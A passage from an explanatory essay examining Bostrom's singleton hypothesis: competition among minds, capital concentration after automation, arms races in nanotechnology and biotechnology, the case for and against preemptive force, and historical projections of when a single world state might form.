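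Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would hesitate. Scruples about lying or causing suffering could also be a handicap. One can add that postponing pleasure for five centuries is a real loss to whoever lives through them, and that people who do so may forget what they were saving for.

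The outsourcing scenario ends in disaster only if the conscious owners replace themselves as well as their workers, or if the machines come to own the resources. Carlsmith separates the labour in an economy from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. A parent who hires a guard for the children does not need the guard to love them. Similarly, conscious owners could employ mindless modules and live well on the proceeds, and Bostrom himself says that mindless robots might be useful. For the disaster to happen, intelligence without consciousness must also be possible and cheaper. Carlsmith regards this as an open question, because any mind that can model itself well might be conscious.

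Another hope is that art and play will survive because they are ways of showing off. A peacock's extravagant tail signals fitness because only a fit bird can grow one, and much human display may work the same way. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Uploads would not need to attract mates, auditors could inspect a mind's abilities directly, and a lot of extravagant display is worthless anyway. He cites the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

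The most direct recent challenge is that competition produced human values. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk given in December 2025, points out that cooperative groups beat loners, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. It also rejects the idea that a single winning type replaces all others. Plankton compete fiercely in an almost uniform ocean yet remain diverse, partly because when one species becomes common, selection favours others that specialize against it.

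Neither point weakens Bostrom's argument much. An ecology of unconscious modules could be rich and diverse without containing anyone conscious. He had also granted that play evolved because it was useful, and asked only whether it would stay useful. The talk lists conditions under which competition rewards cooperative values, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, memory of past behaviour and limited computing power, but concedes that artificial minds may not meet them. A mind that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it would have no use for a general rule against cheating. Cooperation among equals also gives nobody a reason to look after those with nothing to offer, who might include most human beings after full automation.

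### Would secure property be enough?

By the time the two groups in the first row of the table are equally wealthy, the hobbyists are about 11,000 times richer than they were at the start, so they have lost only in relative terms. If nobody can take their property, it is not obvious that they need a singleton, or even a tax.

The first of Bostrom's three replies is that property may not stay secure. Maximizers who own nearly everything could seize the rest, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. An enforcer strong enough to stop them would already be close to a singleton. Bostrom also weakens this reply. He doubts that open conflict would wipe out the hobbyists, because alliances would probably include members of both groups, and some hobbyists would end up on the winning side. If minds could commit permanently to an alliance, those hobbyists might be safe for good. But the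 victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and he would rather reach a singleton without a war.

Bostrom's second reply is that values drift. If one hobbyist in a thousand became a maximizer each year and none changed back, half the hobbyists would be gone in about 700 years, whatever the growth rates. But the technology that he expects to keep a singleton's distant colonists loyal should also let ordinary hobbyists preserve their own values. He suggests a way to do this in a note on "safety pacts", which would let trusted friends reverse a change the person would not have approved of beforehand.

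The third reply is that the survival of hobbyists is a public good, so everybody would leave others to pay for it. This explains why a market would spend too little on the distant future, but it does not show that the hobbyists would disappear, because people also pay for their own pleasures. Ensuring the hobbyists' survival would not require a world authority either, since a large country could decide to pay for it alone, although it would then grow a little more slowly than its rivals.

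So the argument depends mostly on the worry about robbery. But even if property were secure, the maximizers would reach the unclaimed parts of the universe first, and whatever hobbyists might have done there would be lost.

Economists have recently reached a similar result without assuming any theft. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) note that capital has so far needed workers. Extra hammers are of little use without extra people to swing them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once machines can do all the work, accumulating capital no longer has this effect. Almost everything then eventually belongs to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, and in particular to those who save the most and invest for the longest run. Trammell and Patel think a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially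 the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been.

This argument matches the first row of the table, with family fortunes in place of species of mind, and it also requires a global remedy. The prediction is less bleak than Bostrom's, since patient heirs may still be conscious and enjoy music. It also depends on many economic assumptions. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply published ten days later, lists some of them, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax.

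### Must it be a singleton?

Bostrom says only a singleton could control evolution. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists three conditions that might each be enough: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. The last is the clearest gap in Bostrom's argument. If a small country or a single star system could hold off any attacker, it could live as it liked, even as its rivals grew and its share of the universe shrank.

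Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Hardly anyone would have chosen this outcome for humanity, but nobody could prevent it. The example supports Bostrom's view that competition is powerful, but gives less support to his view that it could remove what people value, because farmers still loved, joked and made music.

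The kind of coordination that would help depends on who is competing. Carlsmith notes that if every colonist would prefer a slower race, they all gain from an agreement, and better technology may make agreements easier to keep. Locusts would refuse because they want to burn resources. Somebody would have to prevent their creation or limit their growth by force, and Carlsmith finds that degree of control frightening even though he thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of it. Any estimate of the stakes is guesswork. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but wanted serious precautions wherever attackers in space might have the advantage.

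Competition might also produce a singleton without anyone intending it as a remedy. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* describes a scenario in which artificial minds merge, perhaps until only one is left, because the parts of one large mind can coordinate better than separate minds can by bargaining. The merged mind's values would have to appeal to the minds that joined, so an obsession with paperclips is unlikely, but they would not have to appeal to anyone too weak to be worth recruiting.

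Assadi shows how to estimate the danger. Someone might give a world government a 40% chance, strong coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. If competition is certain to decide the future in that case, this person must give at least a 15% probability to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi leaves open how bad such a future would be, so the probability of the loss Bostrom feared could be lower.

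## Dangerous inventions and arms races

The evolutionary disaster would unfold over generations, but other disasters in Bostrom's 2002 paper would be sudden. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely to cause extinction. To deal with such inventions, he proposed regulation, a head start for defences and, as a last resort, preemptive force. He did not connect them to a singleton until 2006, when he was mostly concerned with a different problem, arms races between states.

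### Why a ban would leak

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. In a world with many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, a ban on the easily hidden technology that Joy feared could hardly prevent every violation. An imperfect ban is often good enough. A treaty that stops most of the trade in ozone-destroying chemicals achieves most of its purpose, because a smuggler who sells a few tonnes does only a little damage. But a single violation could be terminal if the banned technology is a weapon that copies itself in the wild.

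Persuading most countries to sign would therefore not be enough. Paying the holdouts to sign might fail, because each country whose signature was essential could demand a high price, and the bargaining could prevent a treaty that would have left everybody better off.

Careful engineers could make accidents unlikely, for example by building replicators that depend on a chemical not found in nature. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, asked nanotechnologists not to build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. An article in Communications of the ACM praised this narrow kind of relinquishment but warned that giving up whole fields would drive them underground, leaving the expertise with the least responsible people. Voluntary guidelines work only on people willing to follow them, and Bostrom worried more about malice and about armies that might risk accidents for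 a military advantage.

### The nanotechnology case

Bostrom imagined a case in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a general-purpose machine that makes objects atom by atom. Experts can tell that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence against them. Designs for such replicators may be on the internet, and because most of the underlying research is public, other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom concluded that the technology would reach hostile governments, hate groups and perhaps eventually "lone psychopaths", and that sooner or later somebody would use it to destroy the biosphere. The only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until defences were in place.

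The responsible countries would begin by agreeing to monitor assemblers thoroughly and limit their uses for a time, but not to ban them. Drexler had already described in *Engines of Creation* how people might use assemblers safely. They could experiment inside a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, which would incinerate its contents if anyone tried to open it. Outside the laboratory, they would have only "limited assemblers", which make a fixed range of products and cannot be reprogrammed without special tools.

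The coalition would then pressure any country that refused to join. If persuasion failed, it would threaten force and, if necessary, use it. Bostrom wanted the attack to be just large enough to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He also suggested compensating the country's people, most of whom would have had little say in their leaders' decision.

He justified the attack by treating the unregulated programme itself as an act of aggression, even if the country had not attacked anyone. In his view, the programme would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom wrote that national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. He wanted the public to think about such cases in advance, because democracies find it hard to act until they have seen what is at stake,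 and in this case the first demonstration might itself be the existential catastrophe.

### How small risks add up

One careless or malicious actor is enough to cause a disaster, so the risk grows with the number of actors. Suppose 200 actors each have a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a catastrophic weapon. The chance that none does so in a given year is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the combined risk is about 18% a year and about 86% over ten years.

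*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives the general formula. If *E* actors each have a yearly probability *P* of triggering the disaster, the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). The formula assumes that the actors behave independently, that *E* and *P* stay constant, and that the weapon never fails.

Assuming that the actors' risks are independent gives close to the highest possible combined risk. If all 200 actors would release their weapons on the same occasions, for example in the same world war, the combined risk would be only 0.1% a year, or about 1% over ten years. Shared uncertainty about whether the weapon is possible also lowers the risk. If there is an even chance that nobody can build it, the ten-year risk falls from 86% to 43%. Whether the risk is spread evenly hardly affects the total. If 198 of the actors were harmless and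 the other two each had a 10% yearly chance of releasing the weapon, the combined risk would still be 19% a year, although a coalition would then have to deal with only those two.

The actors need not be governments. Sotos found that roughly 180,000 people had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of that many people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, civilization would have an even chance of lasting less than four years. If the work also took so much money that only 2,755 actors could do it, that period would be 251 years. The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, so these figures mainly show how fast the danger grows with the number of people who could create such a plague.

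Uniting 200 states under one world authority would leave their people and laboratories in place, so it would reduce the danger only if the authority made a release by those people less likely.

| Case | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent actors at 0.1% each | 18% | 86% |
| The same actors under one authority that changes nothing else | 18% | 86% |
| One authority that cuts every actor's risk to 0.01% | 2% | 18% |
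| A coalition that makes 180 actors harmless and leaves 20 outside at 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

The last two rows show the same risk. A world authority that misses a tenth of the danger everywhere does no better than a coalition with perfect control over nine tenths of the actors and none over the rest. To bring the ten-year risk down to 1%, an authority would have to cut each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe about two-hundredfold, to one in 200,000 a year. The authority could also cause a catastrophe itself. If the chance of that were 1% a year, the ten-year risk in the third row would rise from 18% to 26%.

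### Getting the defences first

Because bans can be evaded, Bostrom recommended trying to influence the order in which inventions arrive, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He called this differential technological development. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers acquired the means of attack. For biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless responsible countries made them and so widened their lead.

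This policy requires less cooperation than a ban does. Slowing a technology still requires cooperation from nearly everyone who could develop it, but one rich country can pay for a vaccine by itself. Even partial success helps. If the risk is 18% a year, shortening the dangerous period from ten years to three lowers the total risk from 86% to 45%.

Protective research is hard to tell from dangerous research. The lethal mousepox came out of pest-control research, and studies of how a virus evades a vaccine produce knowledge an attacker could use. Sotos treats defence as a way to reduce the number of actors who can do catastrophic harm, but adds that defensive technology generally lags behind offensive technology.

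Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early. He thought people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous replicators and the development of adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also wanted better surveillance, because it would make regulations easier to enforce. He acknowledged that dictators could use it too, and in a note he favoured the writer David Brin's idea of "two-way transparency", in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them.

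### When the singleton became a remedy

Bostrom's 2002 paper uses the word "singleton" only in the appendix on evolution, and its main text mentions world government only as something that could go wrong. But Bostrom also wrote there that arms races and the spread of nanotechnology might require a coordinated global strategy. He recommended a gradual move away from national strength towards "an integrated international security system", but left open which policies would lead to it. In the 2004 chapter, he named nanotechnology, engineered pathogens and nuclear arms races as threats, then set them aside and argued for a singleton on evolutionary grounds alone.

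The 2006 note makes the link explicit. Bostrom listed dangerous arms races, including races in future nanotechnological weapons, among the coordination problems that a singleton would solve. He added that arms races are expensive even when they do not end in war. (According to a footnote, the note is a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002, so he may have made the connection somewhat earlier.)

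The note also lists the danger that one state, small group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. The winner might become a singleton, so the remedy is to create a better singleton beforehand. Bostrom thought this could lead to a fairer division of the benefits. One reason to think he was right is that, before the race is decided, each of ten evenly matched countries has only a one-in-ten chance of winning and may prefer a guaranteed share. A country that has already won no longer has that reason to share.

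The list in the 2006 note omits the hate groups and lone psychopaths who made the 2002 case so alarming. This makes sense if the list is about coordination, since two states that both fear an arms race can gain from an agreement, while a person who wants to destroy the world would gain nothing from one. Governments can only stop such a person, and the policing this would require became central to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

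### Gubrud's two instabilities

Bostrom relied on a conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland's physics department for his claim about nanotechnological arms races. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud applied two ideas from the Cold War, the stability of arms races and the stability of crises. An arms race is unstable if a country that surges ahead gains a significant advantage, and stable if rivals will match any increase and being slightly ahead makes little difference. A crisis is unstable if whoever moves first, by mobilizing, seizing territory or attacking, has an advantage in the fighting that follows. The nuclear standoff became fairly stable in both respects once each side was sure it could retaliate, because neither a few hundred extra warheads nor a surprise attack would have brought a meaningful victory.

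Gubrud supposed that self-replicating factories might double in number every fifteen minutes. A country that started an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind, so the rival would have sixteen times as many factories. The race would slow once both sides ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within hours, and the latecomer might then catch up. If the leading country foresaw this, it would have a reason to attack while it was still ahead, so the arms race could quickly become an unstable crisis.

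Gubrud expected first strikes to be most advantageous in the oceans and in orbit, where the two sides' machines would be mixed together. Tiny sensors would make submarines impossible to hide. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, while the defender's warning could travel no faster than light, and the defender would have less time to react the closer together the machines were. Gubrud also thought that nuclear weapons might not deter an attack if assemblers could dig shelters for whole populations and mass-produce interceptors. But he allowed that countries might instead build warheads by the million and reach a new and more terrifying balance.

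The arms race would be less stable the shorter the doubling time was relative to the time a rival needs to notice and respond. If the factories doubled once a year, a country that responded within a month would be only about 6% behind. Gubrud's figure of fifteen minutes is for a technology that does not exist. Kosal writes in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the promised new class of weapons "remains to be realized". HCSS's *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2009), based on 59 foresight studies, found it unclear whether nanotechnology would ignite an arms race. Gubrud argued that factories fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence would raise the same problem without assemblers, though probably with slower doubling. His two ideas also apply to other technologies. For *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, 30 experts scored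 twelve technologies on arms race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles, and on average they expected the effects to be negative.

Gubrud was more hopeful about inspection than his scenario might suggest. A secret laboratory is hard to find, but a country cannot easily hide a massive build-up from monitors on its own soil. But he saw no way to avoid war without "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime". Bostrom used the first part of that phrase in 2002. Gubrud did not want a world government that could become a tyranny, and he would have let countries keep their own laws and customs. The regime he proposed would be a singleton only if it could compel its strongest members.

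### Objections to striking first

Governments would rarely be as sure of the danger, or of who is causing it, as they are in Bostrom's nanotechnology case. The small laboratories and ordinary materials that make a ban easy to evade also make it hard to know whom to attack. Suppose that 10 of 200 countries have secret programmes, and that the coalition's intelligence agencies detect nine of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the other 190. The coalition would then suspect 18 or 19 countries, about half of them innocent, and would miss one guilty country. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

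The attack might also start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent. Attacking looks better than waiting if the programme has a 90% chance of ending in extinction and the attack has a 10% chance of starting an equally destructive war, but it is worse if the programme's chance is only 5%. Bostrom limited his argument to cases in which inaction would lead to catastrophe "with high probability", but the governments estimating that probability would be frightened and in a hurry.

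In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had rejected a related policy, the use of military force to suppress research throughout the world. Since nobody could verify compliance from outside, one power would have to conquer and occupy hostile countries that had nuclear weapons. It would then have to refrain from developing the technology itself and keep watch everywhere forever. He thought only policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development indefinitely, and that this would be roughly as dangerous as the technology. Bostrom's plan avoids part of this criticism because his coalition would keep its assemblers, work on defences and hold others back only until the defences were ready. But the coalition would still need a way to deal with a nuclear-armed country that refused, and Drexler's point about conquest applies fully to that case.

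Gubrud expected even the threat of violence to drive countries out of a weak arms control regime during a crisis, so a coalition that relied on threats might lose the inspections it depended on. Countries outside the coalition might also build more weapons to protect themselves. However, a credible threat could persuade a government that holding out was pointless, making an attack unnecessary. That seems plausible for a small country with no powerful allies, but much less so for Russia or China.

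### Creating a singleton by force

Setting up a permanent supreme authority by force would be more dangerous than destroying one country's programme. Rivals might tolerate a limited attack on another country, but they would have strong reason to resist losing their own independence permanently. Bostrom warned in 2006 that creating a singleton could be costly and risky, especially if one nation or group tried to do it by force while its opponents still had significant power. He added that trying to prevent a singleton could be too. For instance, if one country's lead were already overwhelming, resistance might kill many people without changing the outcome.

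A lead of that size might never occur. Gubrud thought that developing assemblers a few years early would be very expensive and that the lead would be short. The leading country would have to decide quickly whether to impose a world order, while nuclear arsenals still protected its rivals and its own politicians were reluctant to start an unprovoked war. Yet he thought the strongest reason to expect an arms race was the fear that somebody might gain such a lead. An open attempt to create a singleton would confirm that fear and could cause the war that the singleton was meant to prevent.

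Drexler expected the leader in nanotechnology to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. He thought it would probably use its strength to stop opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt. He hoped the leader would be an alliance of democracies, and he wanted this "leading force" to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. It is hard to see how the leader could stop its opponents without threatening that control, since their laboratories would be on their own territory.

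Bostrom's 2002 coalition might face the same choice. If it alone had free use of assemblers, monitored everyone else and could force any country to comply, it would already have most of what a singleton needs. Bostrom meant the controls to last only until reliable defences were ready, but he did not explain who could make the coalition give them up.

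## The claim that history is heading toward a singleton

Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton are separate from his reasons for expecting one. In his 2006 note, he stated the singleton hypothesis as the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will "(eventually)" form a singleton, without committing to a date. He called its truth an open question but thought it "more likely true than not".

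He gave four general reasons. Societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now have international bodies above them. New technologies may make central control easier. If the problems that a singleton would solve become more pressing, more people may come to want one. And a catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars did when they led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. (He also thought that a single agency might gain a decisive technological lead, which could produce a singleton without any of this.)

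### From half a million villages to 193 states

Bostrom cited *Nonzero* (1999), a book by the journalist Robert Wright, for the historical trend. In his summary of the book, Metanexus' *Nonzero*, Wright starts from game theory. Tennis is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss. The three Apollo 13 astronauts were in a non-zero-sum game because they would either all get home or all die. Wright argues that new technologies keep creating chances for mutual gain among more people over longer distances, and that people then build the institutions needed to collect the gains. For example, when he bought a Honda minivan, he helped to pay thousands of workers in several countries. In *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of the book, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama wrote that Wright does "an astonishingly effective job of finding directionality in history".

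Wright thought it almost inevitable that social organization would grow to "planetary breadth". But he added that globalization had already brought it there, at a time when the world had nearly two hundred sovereign states. Countries can build a car together and still keep separate armies. So Wright could be entirely correct about the trend even if a singleton never forms, and Bostrom needs a further reason to think that interdependence will lead to a common authority.

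The anthropologist Robert Carneiro studied something closer to what Bostrom needs, the number of independent political units. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he estimated that the number peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, when most units were self-governing villages, and had since fallen to 193. These figures are rough; in 1978 he had put the peak at 600,000, around 1000 BC.

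Carneiro thought that war had driven the decline, but only where the losers had nowhere to go. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose village of about 145 people was independent. Their farming was more productive than that of the Inca, who had an empire of some ten million, so a food surplus could not be enough to produce a state. He argued that the difference was the land. A defeated village in Amazonia could move and clear another patch of forest. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in short river valleys with desert on both sides, and once a valley was full, a defeated village had to stay and submit. Villages became chiefdoms, and chiefdoms that conquered their neighbours became states. Carneiro found similar barriers around the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Valley of Mexico. The Maya had states without any such barrier, so he added that crowding by neighbours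 could also trap people, though more slowly.

The theory has an implication for the singleton hypothesis that Carneiro did not draw in the lecture. The whole Earth now resembles a Peruvian valley, because a defeated country cannot move elsewhere. Space settlements would make it more like Amazonia again. Independent colonies within reach would prevent a singleton, so the trend on Earth might have to finish before they are founded.

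### Measuring concentration

A simple count of states gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) used an "effective number" of states that gives large ones more weight. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's land. If four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, the squares add up to about 0.333 and the effective number is about 3. If one state holds all the land, the effective number is 1.

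Taagepera, a political scientist, took the areas mostly from historical atlases covering 5,000 years. Before the first states, the effective number may have been close to a million. It fell to about 30 under the Mongols and to a record low of 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. By 1995, after decolonization and the breakup of the Soviet Union, it had risen to 24. An exponential curve in which the number halves about every 365 years fits the whole record fairly well, although actual values differ from it by up to a factor of ten.

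The most obvious objection to the trend is that the number of states has grown since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and has 193 today, mostly because colonies became independent. But Taagepera's curve gives an effective number of about 34 for 1925 and 29 for 1995. The world of 1925 was far more concentrated than the curve implied, and the collapse of the empires brought it back close to the curve. He also thought further fragmentation could have only a limited effect. Even if Quebec, Tibet, Kashmir and all of Russia's non-Russian republics became independent, the effective number would stay below 30.

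Population data support the claim much less than territory does. When Taagepera used shares of the world's people instead of its land, the effective number of states was about 5 around AD 100, in the time of Rome and Han China. It returned to that level after 1800 and then rose to 15 by 1995. He describes it as essentially stationary since AD 100. Much of the later concentration of territory came from large states absorbing steppe, desert and tundra where few people lived. He points out that no land of this kind is left to claim except Antarctica, so any state that sets a new record for size will have to take land from other states.

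### When the lines reach one

Several researchers have extended such trends to the point where one state remains. Taagepera's land curve reaches that point around the year 3800 and his population curve around 4300. He compares these dates with three earlier projections. In 1967, Raoul Naroll gave a world state an even chance by 2200. In 1973, Marano projected that the largest empire would cover all the land by 3500. In 1978, Carneiro expected the number of political units to reach one around 2300.

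Taagepera returned to the question with Miroslav Nemčok in *More People, Fewer States* (2024), which finds a single world state highly unlikely much before the year 3000. One chapter, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, repeats the calculation with the effective number of states. Another, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, extrapolates the growth of the largest state.

The forum post *One World Government by 2150* is at the other extreme. It fits a line to the size of the largest election ever held, which has doubled about every 30 years and reached 642 million voters in 2024. The line meets the projected world population around 2150, but an election of that size would require everyone alive to vote, including babies.

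| Projection | Trend extended | Single state by |
|---|---|---|
| *One World Government by 2150* | voters in the largest election | 2150 |
| Naroll, 1967 | historical empires | 2200 (even chance) |
| Carneiro, 1978 | number of political units | 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Taagepera | effective number, by land | 3800 |
| Taagepera | effective number, by population | 4300 |
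| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | effective number, by land | 3700 |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | effective number, by population | 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | largest state's share of land | 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | largest state's share of population | 5300 |

The 2024 book averages its four dates to get a single date, around the year 4600. A note on the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) gives 4616, which is very precise for an average of dates that span 1,600 years.

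The early dates depend on special assumptions. Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. For Carneiro's 193 states to become one by 2300, their number would have to fall about eight times as fast as it has on average since 1500 BC. At that average rate, the number would reach one only around 4350.

Taagepera warned that extrapolation is not prediction, especially when nobody has a quantitative account of what produces the curve. But if the trend does continue, the later projections in the table put a single state roughly 1,500 to 3,300 years away. Anyone who expects a singleton within the next few centuries has to rely on something other than the trend, such as a new technology or a deliberate decision to create one.

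### Collapse and chance

Large states have also broken up throughout recorded history. Among 78 that had risen and fallen, Taagepera found that the median state stayed above half its peak size for 130 years, and that this duration had not changed in five millennia, even as states grew larger. The Mongol Empire covered 24 million square kilometres in 1309, and a year later its largest successor covered 11 million. In the late 1100s, the largest empire in the world was only about half the size the Persian Empire had been seventeen centuries earlier.

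The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould questioned whether a record of growth shows any direction. In *Full House* (1996), he compared the rise of complex life to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and a gutter. The drunkard has no preference for the gutter, but he ends up in it because he cannot walk through the wall. Life began about as simple as it can be, so aimless change could make the most complex organisms more complex over time, while most organisms remained bacteria.

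Gould was writing about biology, but political units also started near their minimum size, because they cannot get much smaller than a family. Random mergers and splits would make the largest state grow for a while even if size brought no advantage. But they do not explain why self-governing villages have almost disappeared while bacteria still thrive. The wars Carneiro describes explain that better than chance does. Gould's comparison also supports Bostrom in one way, because the drunkard who staggers at random eventually falls into the gutter. If the world can enter a singleton but not leave it, random mergers and splits could eventually produce one.

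### Is the last merger like the others?

Carneiro called the trend toward a world state irresistible, though he thought it would take hundreds of years and maybe thousands. He also said that societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty, so states usually grow by conquest. But nuclear weapons have made it close to suicidal for one great power to conquer another. Conquest may therefore be unable to merge the remaining states into one, even though it has already reduced half a million political units to 193.

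The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks that destructive weapons help bring about a world state. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that individuals and groups struggle to have others recognize them as subjects. Hegel believed that this struggle eventually gives individuals a shared identity and a state, but that states would remain separate. Wendt extends the process to states. Without a common authority, they compete in weapons, war becomes more destructive, and going without recognition from other states becomes harder to bear. He expects the world to pass through five stages, each responding to instabilities in the one before: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state.

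Wendt acknowledges that "inevitable" is a strong word, and compares the process to a puppy growing into a dog. The puppy doesn't aim to become a dog, and it may fall ill or die, but it will become one if nothing interrupts its growth. Wendt allows that progress may stall for long periods, and his argument doesn't depend on his guess of 100 to 200 years. This makes the theory hard to test, since another five centuries of separate states would be compatible with it. Nobody has seen a world of states mature, so the theory also lacks the kind of evidence biologists have from watching many puppies grow up.

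Shannon (2005) replied in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that very little apart from death is beyond the power of human free will. Wendt leaves room for choice along the way, so they disagree about whether people could indefinitely refuse the last step to a world state. It seems possible that they could, since a few great powers that recognize one another as equals and cannot safely attack one another might have little reason to go further. Even if Wendt is right, his world state might not be a singleton, because it would not need a single army or a central decision-making body.

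Two studies of long-run political change differ over whether the world can become more unified through ever larger leading powers. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* holds that the trend toward larger leading powers continues from the Dutch to the British to the United States, though decolonization masks it. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* suggests that this path can go no further, because no single state is large enough to replace the United States. A union of several states could still do so, but they would have to agree to form it.

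### Technology and cryptography

Bostrom's second reason may explain much of the first. The size of states has depended on how well rulers could control distant subordinates. Carneiro describes how the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, left conquered chiefs in office, and one of them stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, whose chiefdom in Virginia had 163 villages, replaced such chiefs with his brothers and sons. Taagepera links the jump in the size of empires around 600 BC to better administration. Persia sent messages through relay stations, and China later divided control of each province among three officials who watched one another. Taagepera suggests that the compass and the telegraph helped produce the even larger empires of modern times.

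Faster messages can hardly produce another jump, because they already cross the world in a fraction of a second, and the great colonial empires fell apart after the telegraph had connected them. The technologies on Bostrom's list would have to work differently. With surveillance and reliable lie detection, a ruler would know which subordinates were disloyal. Mind control could prevent disloyalty, and artificial intelligence could do the watching and administration that once required officials who might rebel.

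Bostrom also wrote that cryptography could make a singleton less likely. It lets people send messages that nobody can read without the right key. As more of life and the economy moves online, wider use of cryptography could make it harder to discover a conspiracy or find income to tax. An agency that could do neither would lack both of the powers that define a singleton. Bostrom limited the point to singletons that rely on strong central control. A singleton based on a shared moral code would depend less on reading people's messages, although its followers would still have to detect cheats.

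Cryptography protects people only while the ciphers remain unbroken, and even then only partly. A camera can film the screen on which someone reads a decrypted message, and lie detectors would work on the person who knows the key. Encryption does not hide a tank factory. A government could also ban encryption or make manufacturers build in a way around it. Encryption would probably help small groups hide from a singleton more than it would help a large country resist one.

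### Demand and disasters

Bostrom's third reason is that support for a singleton could grow if the world needs one to solve its coordination problems and those problems become more prominent. He added that if the drawbacks and risks outweigh the benefits, "enlightened resistance" may make a singleton less likely. Even widespread support might not be enough, because creating a singleton is itself a coordination problem, and the states that most need a common authority are those that trust one another least.

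Disasters can lead to new institutions, as the world wars did, but neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations could overrule its strongest members. The 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy failed even though they came just after the most destructive war in history. Covid-19 did not lead to a stronger authority either.

Disasters also break up large states. According to Taagepera's tables, the Ottoman Empire lost about 70% of its territory between 1913 and 1921. France and its colonies covered 11.3 million square kilometres in 1946 and 0.7 million in 1962. The two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but they also helped to destroy several of the world's largest empires.

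### What "eventually" does

Bostrom leaves the date open, and so does a research proposal that names Peter Turchin, a scientist of historical dynamics then at the University of Connecticut (Turchin 2005). The proposal says the growth of states will "probably eventually" produce a single world state. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, such claims are much easier to satisfy. Bostrom attached no numbers to his claim, so the model below is a reconstruction with illustrative rates.

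If humanity cannot go extinct and a singleton has the same chance *p* of forming each year, the chance that none has formed after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For any *p* above zero, this approaches zero as *n* grows, so a singleton is certain to form eventually. At 0.2% a year, the average wait is 500 years.

The risk of extinction lowers the probability that a singleton ever forms, because the world may end first. If the yearly chance is 0.2% for a singleton and 0.1% for extinction, the probability that the singleton comes first is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about two thirds.

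| Time allowed | Chance of a singleton, no extinction | Chance of a singleton, extinction at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 18% | 17% |
| 500 years | 63% | 52% |
| 1,000 years | 86% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

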